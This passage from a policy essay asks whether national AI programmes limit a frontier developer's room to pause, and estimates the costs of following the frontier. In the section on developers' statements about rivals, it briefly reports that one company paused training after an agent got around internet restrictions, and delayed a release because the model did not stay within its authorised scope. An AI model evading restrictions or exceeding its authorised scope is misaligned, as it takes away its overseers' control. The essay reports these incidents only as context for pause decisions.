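The example assumes that followers keep the same speed, but some of their speed comes from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. Followers train on the leader's outputs, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

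ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following a leader. The longer estimate starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP calculates that distillation recovers about half of that lead. If the Chinese developers lost all the benefits of following when the leader paused, they would need 13 or 14 months to reach its level instead of about seven.

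If the leader paused, followers might keep some of the benefits of following, because the leader's existing models would still be for sale. Followers could continue to learn from these models until they had nearly caught up, and would then have to advance on their own. A pause might therefore make it harder to overtake the leader than to catch up with it. If the leader instead keeps developing models but waits longer to release each one, followers have less to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen.

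Leading developers also try to make it harder for followers to train on their models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning, along with other measures, may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find workarounds. Chinese companies can still see what the models do when they write code and check that code by running it.

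National projects that adapt foreign open-weight models depend even more on others. If a pause also stopped new open releases, these projects could keep improving their language data and tools but would have no stronger base model to build on. A project that trains from scratch could continue if it had enough chips and the United States did not restrict its supply as part of the pause.

A pause could also speed a follower up. Its government might see a chance to catch up and provide emergency funding, or researchers from that country left idle at the leading company might return home. If the national project in the example then advanced 50 percent faster than the leader used to, it would draw level after 12 months instead of 18. But new funding takes time to produce a model. Japan's trillion-parameter model, for example, is not due until the end of the decade. A follower could hardly install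 extra chips and train a model during a three-month pause, but it might during a two-year pause.

A leader that keeps racing can also push other governments to spend more. South Korea planned its separate frontier programme after Claude Mythos appeared, so pausing might reduce that pressure.

### The lead a developer thinks it has

A developer decides how long to pause based on the lead it believes it has. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a cautious company assumes a six-month lead when it really has 12 months, it gives up half the time it could have spent on safety.

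Public comparisons can make the lead look smaller than it is. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. Inflated benchmark scores could hide more of the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long. A national model that writes excellent Korean but is far behind in science and coding doesn't threaten a leader worried about AI that can build its own successor.

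Governments can add to the confusion by advertising their projects. South Korea's original goal of 95 percent of frontier performance sounded like a serious challenge, but the three surviving teams were at least nine months behind. A foreign politician looking for a reason to oppose a pause could quote the goal and ignore the test results. Publishing honest scores would help. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing everyone's capabilities is dangerous when the top two teams are close, but a leader that knows it is far ahead can take full safety precautions and still win.

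Followers' intentions also matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) typically assumes that another actor is already racing or will probably start. It defines an actor as racing if getting to AGI first is the main goal behind that actor's decisions about frontier AI. A government that wants a model for tax letters and hospital notes is not racing by this definition, and it could say so clearly.

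### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and does not commit the company to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

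*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the change, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that the company was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not happened yet. The argument is sound for close rivals, but a developer 18 months behind can't set the pace at the frontier. Its model might still be dangerous because of abilities that frontier models had 18 months earlier, but a pause by the leader would not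 prevent that.

The policy also contains commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that "other relevant AI developers" are doing the same. Whether national projects affect these commitments therefore depends on how "relevant" is defined. If it covered every country that trains a large model, any of their governments could release Anthropic by refusing to join. A more sensible definition would include only developers that could catch up during the planned pause.

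OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its own models. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it did not mention rivals in that condition.

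Meta took a different position. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If Meta stayed out of a joint pause, it would probably limit the pause much more than any national project would, because it has far more chips and money.

In November, Amodei called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (also reported by ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend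 the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

Anthropic has given up some of its lead before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. So it treats its lead as something it can give up, though it no longer promises to do so.

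China is the rival that matters most in the political debate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and wants tighter controls on chips, model theft and distillation to prevent that. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also considers the American lead large enough for reasonable precautions.

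No leading developer appears to have publicly cited a French, Korean, Japanese or Indian model as a reason not to pause. The closest statement is a warning from Leicht, an outside analyst, that open models from middle powers would leave American companies and officials little time if they were only four months behind. Such models don't exist yet. The lack of public statements is only modest evidence that national models don't reduce the leader's room to pause, since a company that wants to persuade Washington will name China even if it has other competitors in mind. Still, it is consistent with the fact that American and Chinese rivals are closer to the leader than almost any national project.

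### How followers could help a pause

Followers might also make a long pause easier to agree on. A pause freezes the ranking of developers, so countries without good models may fear that agreeing to one would make them permanently dependent. China's Global Times objected to Amodei's September essay on similar grounds, calling it an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A government whose public services already run on a model it controls would have less to fear. However, stored open weights would offer much of the same reassurance, and neither they nor a national model would give the government the frontier abilities that the pause would keep in American or Chinese hands.

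In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity allows the leader to be safer, but only the second team's enmity affects this. If a national model makes Japan feel secure, Anthropic's closest competitors are still just as eager to win. Japan's attitude would matter only if a pause lasted long enough for a Japanese project to catch up.

A national programme could also help verify a pause. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its training run or will see the new one. Amodei's answer is to give independent evaluators inside the company roughly the same access as employees. A national programme's engineers would be well suited to this work because they have trained a large model themselves. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have so far withheld full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.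 Companies would be even more reluctant to admit engineers from a foreign competitor, so the programme would probably have to lend them to an independent testing institute.

The government behind a trailing project could promise not to train a model beyond the level at which the leader stopped. If its project were 18 months behind, the promise would not limit its training for about the first 18 months, and the leader could plan a longer pause without worrying that the project would overtake it. The government would have to let inspectors check its largest training runs, since otherwise the leader would have no reason to believe the promise.

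## What the money would buy instead

When a government spends money on a national model, it can't spend that money on other kinds of protection. The value of the best alternative it gives up is the model's opportunity cost. To compare programmes fairly, a government has to ask how much protection each one adds per euro, beyond what the country would have anyway.

### The price of staying behind

Following costs much less than leading. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5 times a year, so last year's best model cost less than a third as much to train as this year's. Researchers also keep finding more efficient methods, so reaching last year's level now takes less computing than it did then. The usual estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the computing needed for a given level falls threefold each year.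 Reproducing a one-year-old model therefore costs

1 / (3.5 × 3) ≈ 1/10

of today's frontier training run, and reproducing a two-year-old model costs about 1/110.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the efficiency gain at sixfold a year. It compares models within Llama families, which Meta trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing, to measure how much capability extra computing adds. It then attributes any further improvement in newer models to better methods. Estimates from the three Llama families differ widely, so the plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

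| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost of a one-year-old model | Cost of a two-year-old model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3.5 of today's frontier run | 1/12 |
| Threefold | 1/10 | 1/110 |
| Sixfold | 1/21 | 1/440 |
| Fiftyfold | 1/175 | 1/30,600 |

Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computing used in frontier training grows fivefold a year, while its cost grows only 3.5-fold. With a threefold efficiency gain, cheaper chips lower the cost of matching a one-year-old model from a tenth of the cost of a current frontier model to about a fifteenth.

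A country that stays exactly one year behind, however, pays about a tenth of the frontier price every year, so its bill grows as fast as that price, 3.5 times a year. A training run that costs €50 million now would cost €175 million next year and more than €600 million the year after. If the government froze its budget, its model would fall about six months further behind each year. Growth in frontier training has not been perfectly steady. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected the earlier trend to resume, perhaps only briefly.

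Small programmes may not get the full efficiency gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. They could account for gains of less than a hundredfold at that scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from methods that save more as training runs get larger, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that progress has favoured large-scale training, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* found little sign of this in its data. A country one year behind the frontier still trains at a large scale, so it probably gets most of the savings, but a university with a few hundred chips may not.

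### What the training run leaves out

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate its share of research and development computing costs at 9.6 percent for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Developers must also pay staff, who account for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI.

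If a frontier training run costs $500 million, which fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026, a run for a model one year behind costs about $48 million. If a national programme spends its computing budget the way MiniMax or Z.ai does, its whole computing bill is $210 million to $390 million. Adding staff costs in the proportions Epoch AI gives brings the total to $300 million to $760 million. The same calculation gives a total of $28 million to $72 million for a model two years behind.

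The range is wide because it combines ratios from different companies and years. It is roughly in line with what real followers have spent. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over four quarters and Z.ai spent $216 million. Those figures are from 2024 and 2025, and both companies may have saved money by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. A national programme that refuses to distil, or that American developers block from doing so, will need more money. None of these figures includes the cost of buying data or running the finished model for the public.

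### From a few million dollars to $500 billion

Several countries have spent far less than that on language models. The Dutch government gave GPT-NL €13.5 million in 2023, and Singapore announced S$70 million for its programme the same year. India's AI mission has a budget of a little over $1 billion, but this also pays for chips, data and start-ups. These are announced budgets, and audited accounts of what a national model cost are hard to find.

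| What the country pays for | Approximate cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Independent testing and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Machines to run models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Woodward and Rogoyski |
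| Training a model one year behind | $300–760 million | The estimate above |
| Japan's national model | Up to 1 trillion yen | Announced support |
| An allied frontier project | $500 billion over four years | Leicht |

The largest announced sums are a poor guide to the price of a model, because much of the money is for data centres that would be useful whichever model they ran. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and the European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion.

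In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a joint project by the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join, would cost roughly $500 billion. He budgets $275–300 billion of this for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Another $80 billion would go towards protecting the project from political opposition, including cheaper electricity for industry and payments to the regions that host data centres, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes". Staff would cost $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay without offering shares that might rise sharply in value. Buying existing companies and renting computing until the new data centres open would cost about $25 billion each. The rest would go towards energy and access to foreign coding agents.

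Leicht says that he is no expert on data centres and claims only that his estimate is of the right order of magnitude. His price for the chips looks reasonable. Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt data centre at almost $40 billion, which would make his five to six gigawatts cost $200–240 billion, and he deliberately adds a premium for inexperience. The bigger doubt is whether a fixed budget is enough to catch up while leading companies keep spending more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Another tripling would bring OpenAI to $150 billion in 2027, twice what Leicht's project would spend on chips and data centres in an average year. This comparison overstates the project's disadvantage, because OpenAI uses much of its computing to serve customers, which the project would not need to do at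 first.

The project would also use up bargaining power. Washington could block chip sales to the project, so Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials. A country that uses this leverage to protect the project cannot also use it to negotiate access to American models.

He argues that a cheaper national model that trails the frontier would be pointless. It would not help if Washington restricted access to the best models, and if access stayed open, the country should import the better product. He leaves out short cutoffs and price rises, but stored open-weight models already protect against those, so his argument holds unless developers stop releasing open weights.

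### Four ways to spend €1 billion

Take a country with €1 billion to spend over five years, and treat euros and dollars as equal, since the costs are rough anyway.

A country that trains a national model one year behind the frontier could afford only one version. Even if that version cost €300 million, the low estimate, the next year's would cost over €1 billion. With a two-year lag, the money would cover two or three yearly versions. Staff costs would probably grow more slowly than computing costs, so the money might stretch further. But none of it would pay for the machines needed to run the model, and the model can't protect anyone without them.

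The country could buy computing capacity to run stored open-weight models. Leicht's figures imply a cost of up to €100,000 per chip, including a secure data centre. At that upper price, the 6,000 chips that could serve 10 million users in the earlier example would cost €600 million, leaving €400 million for operators, electricity and spare parts.

The money could also subsidise AI adoption by training 500,000 workers and helping their employers reorganise, at €2,000 per worker. If each worker normally produces €80,000 of output a year and the training raises that by 1 percent, the country gains €400 million a year. If the gain is a tenth of that, the programme loses money. Most firms in McKinsey's survey reported no effect on profit, so a government should try this on a small scale first.

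Finally, the money could fund security and evaluation. A testing institute costing €50 million a year for five years would take a quarter of the budget. The remaining €750 million would give 2,500 hospitals, utilities and local authorities €300,000 each for faster patching, backups and two-factor authentication.

| Power | National model | Computing capacity | Adoption and training | Security and evaluation |
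|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off supply | Limits it for routine work, if the country also has chips | Limits it for routine work | Does not limit it, and may deepen dependence | Does not limit it |
| Restricting access or raising prices | Limits it slightly | Limits it for routine work | Limits it slightly, if firms learn to switch providers | Helps to detect a degraded service |
| Attack | Little effect | Allows private analysis of break-ins | Little effect | Limits it most |
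| Influence over information | Limits it for people who use the model | Limits it slightly, with adapted models | Little effect | Exposes it through audits |
| Domination | Does not limit it | Does not limit it | Does not limit it | May give early warning |

The earlier fallback example gives figures for part of this table. In it, stored open weights avoided losses of €95 million a year, and a national model avoided another €19 million. At €200 million a year each, the computing capacity to run the weights avoids about 48 cents of losses per euro spent, and the national model about 10 cents. Neither pays for itself as insurance alone, although the machines can also do useful work on ordinary days.

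A smaller purchase may do better. Suppose a fifth of the capacity is enough for the benefits, hospital and tax systems, which account for half of the losses. That fifth would cost €40 million a year and avoid about €48 million in losses. The next fifth would avoid less because it would protect less important services. Returns diminish in the same way for each of the four choices, so the country should not put the whole €1 billion into any one of them. It could reasonably start by patching the most exposed systems and setting up a testing institute, then buy enough machines for essential services and spend a few million adapting an open-weight model to the national language. Adoption would be a candidate for the remaining money. On the numbers used here, training a model from scratch ranks below all of these, but it would rank higher if developers stopped releasing open-weight models.

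### The South Korean steel mill

The objection to this kind of accounting is that it takes a country's present abilities as given. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that its money and workers would produce more in other industries. The country had almost no iron ore, little domestic demand and a very efficient competitor in nearby Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then declined to lend to POSCO, the planned steel company. *Against Comparative Advantage* recounts that South Korea built a steel mill anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel", and by 1985 its costs were lower than those of Japan's Nippon Steel. In 1991 the World Bank acknowledged that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage.

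The essay argues that a national AI laboratory could change a country's abilities in the same way. Its engineers would learn skills they cannot get by renting a model. Domestic companies could build specialised systems by combining its base model with private data, and some of these systems might become tools that American models call. The laboratory could also take on engineering problems that no single company would pay for, such as training on a mixture of different chips.

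The learning argument has some merit. Motif 3 ranked about sixth among the world's open-weight models, which few people would have predicted for a Korean start-up. Talent may also be easier to keep than it used to be. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

The comparison with steel still makes a national model look better than it should. A good mill stays competitive for decades, while a model needs replacing within a year or two at a rapidly rising price. POSCO had technical help from Japanese steelmakers, whereas American AI developers are trying to stop others from learning from their models. POSCO could also win customers by charging less than other steelmakers, but a national model has to compete with models that are free to download. And POSCO is famous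 because it succeeded, while Nigeria began building the Ajaokuta steelworks around 1980, spent billions of dollars and never got it into full production.

A government that relies on the steel precedent should be able to say what would count as progress. The clearest sign would be that each new model trails the frontier by less than the last, without a matching rise in the budget. A specialised model that beats an adapted foreign one in a fair test would also count.

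### Britain's decision against BritGPT

*Against Comparative Advantage* is by someone who once held the opposite view. He joined the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which considered a national model nicknamed BritGPT and "decided that BritGPT was not a good use of taxpayer money". The taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute, so Britain got a group of expert testers instead.

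A BritGPT from 2023 would now be of little use for most work. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026, so Britain could still buy that level of ability for much less. But by waiting, it missed three years of experience in training large models. The institute also gave Britain no protection against the June shutdown.

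The Tony Blair Institute's paper makes the general case for Britain's choice. Song and colleagues list seven things a government can do to gain more control over its AI future, with access to frontier models first and adoption second. They also suggest pooling national demand, because providers will favour countries that buy as large, organised customers. Their fifth suggestion is to build smaller models suited to national needs, so their advice rules out chasing the frontier but leaves room for something like Ticino's translator. The institute's largest donor, Larry Ellison, founded Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments, and that is a reason to check the advice against other evidence. The McKinsey survey supports the emphasis on adoption.

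### What the programmes have produced

Few national programmes are old enough to judge, and CNAS notes that some projects in its index are not yet operational. Every country that had a project in 2023 has since added more, so governments evidently remain enthusiastic. But the added projects are weak evidence of success, since a government can start a second project because the first disappointed.

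The United Arab Emirates' Falcon programme, one of the longest-running national AI model programmes, showed that a small country can train a respectable model, but not that others will want to build on it. Governments that adapt a foreign model have mostly chosen Llama, Mistral or Gemma, and even the Emirates has a project that uses Qwen.

Germany's Aleph Alpha was a private company that politicians often presented as a national champion. It moved away from competing on large general models in 2024, and the Canadian developer Cohere acquired it in 2026. Its customer base and engineering team kept some of their value, but a government that had counted on Aleph Alpha for an independent German model would now depend on a Canadian company's plans.

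The Swiss model Apertus has the best-documented public use, a confidential translation service in Ticino. But there, as elsewhere, basic figures are missing, in this case the number of documents translated and the cost per document compared with an adapted foreign model. Governments could easily collect both figures and should have them before paying for a successor.

Singapore's SEA-LION programme began in 2023 by training small models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch. It soon switched to adapting foreign models, first Llama, then Gemma, and by late 2025 Qwen. Singapore gave up control over the base model but could apply its own language data and tests to stronger foreign models as they appeared, without paying to train them.
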